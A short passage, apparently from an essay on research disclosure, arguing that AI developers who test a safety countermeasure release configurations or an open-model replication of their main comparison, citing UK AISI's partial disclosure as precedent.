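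UK AISI released configurations without training code, which is a useful precedent for partial disclosure. A company could similarly repeat its main comparison on an open model and release that experiment in full. If it discloses neither the comparison nor an open replication, readers can conclude only that the countermeasure worked in one unknown configuration, and other developers cannot tell how much their own configurations differ from it.
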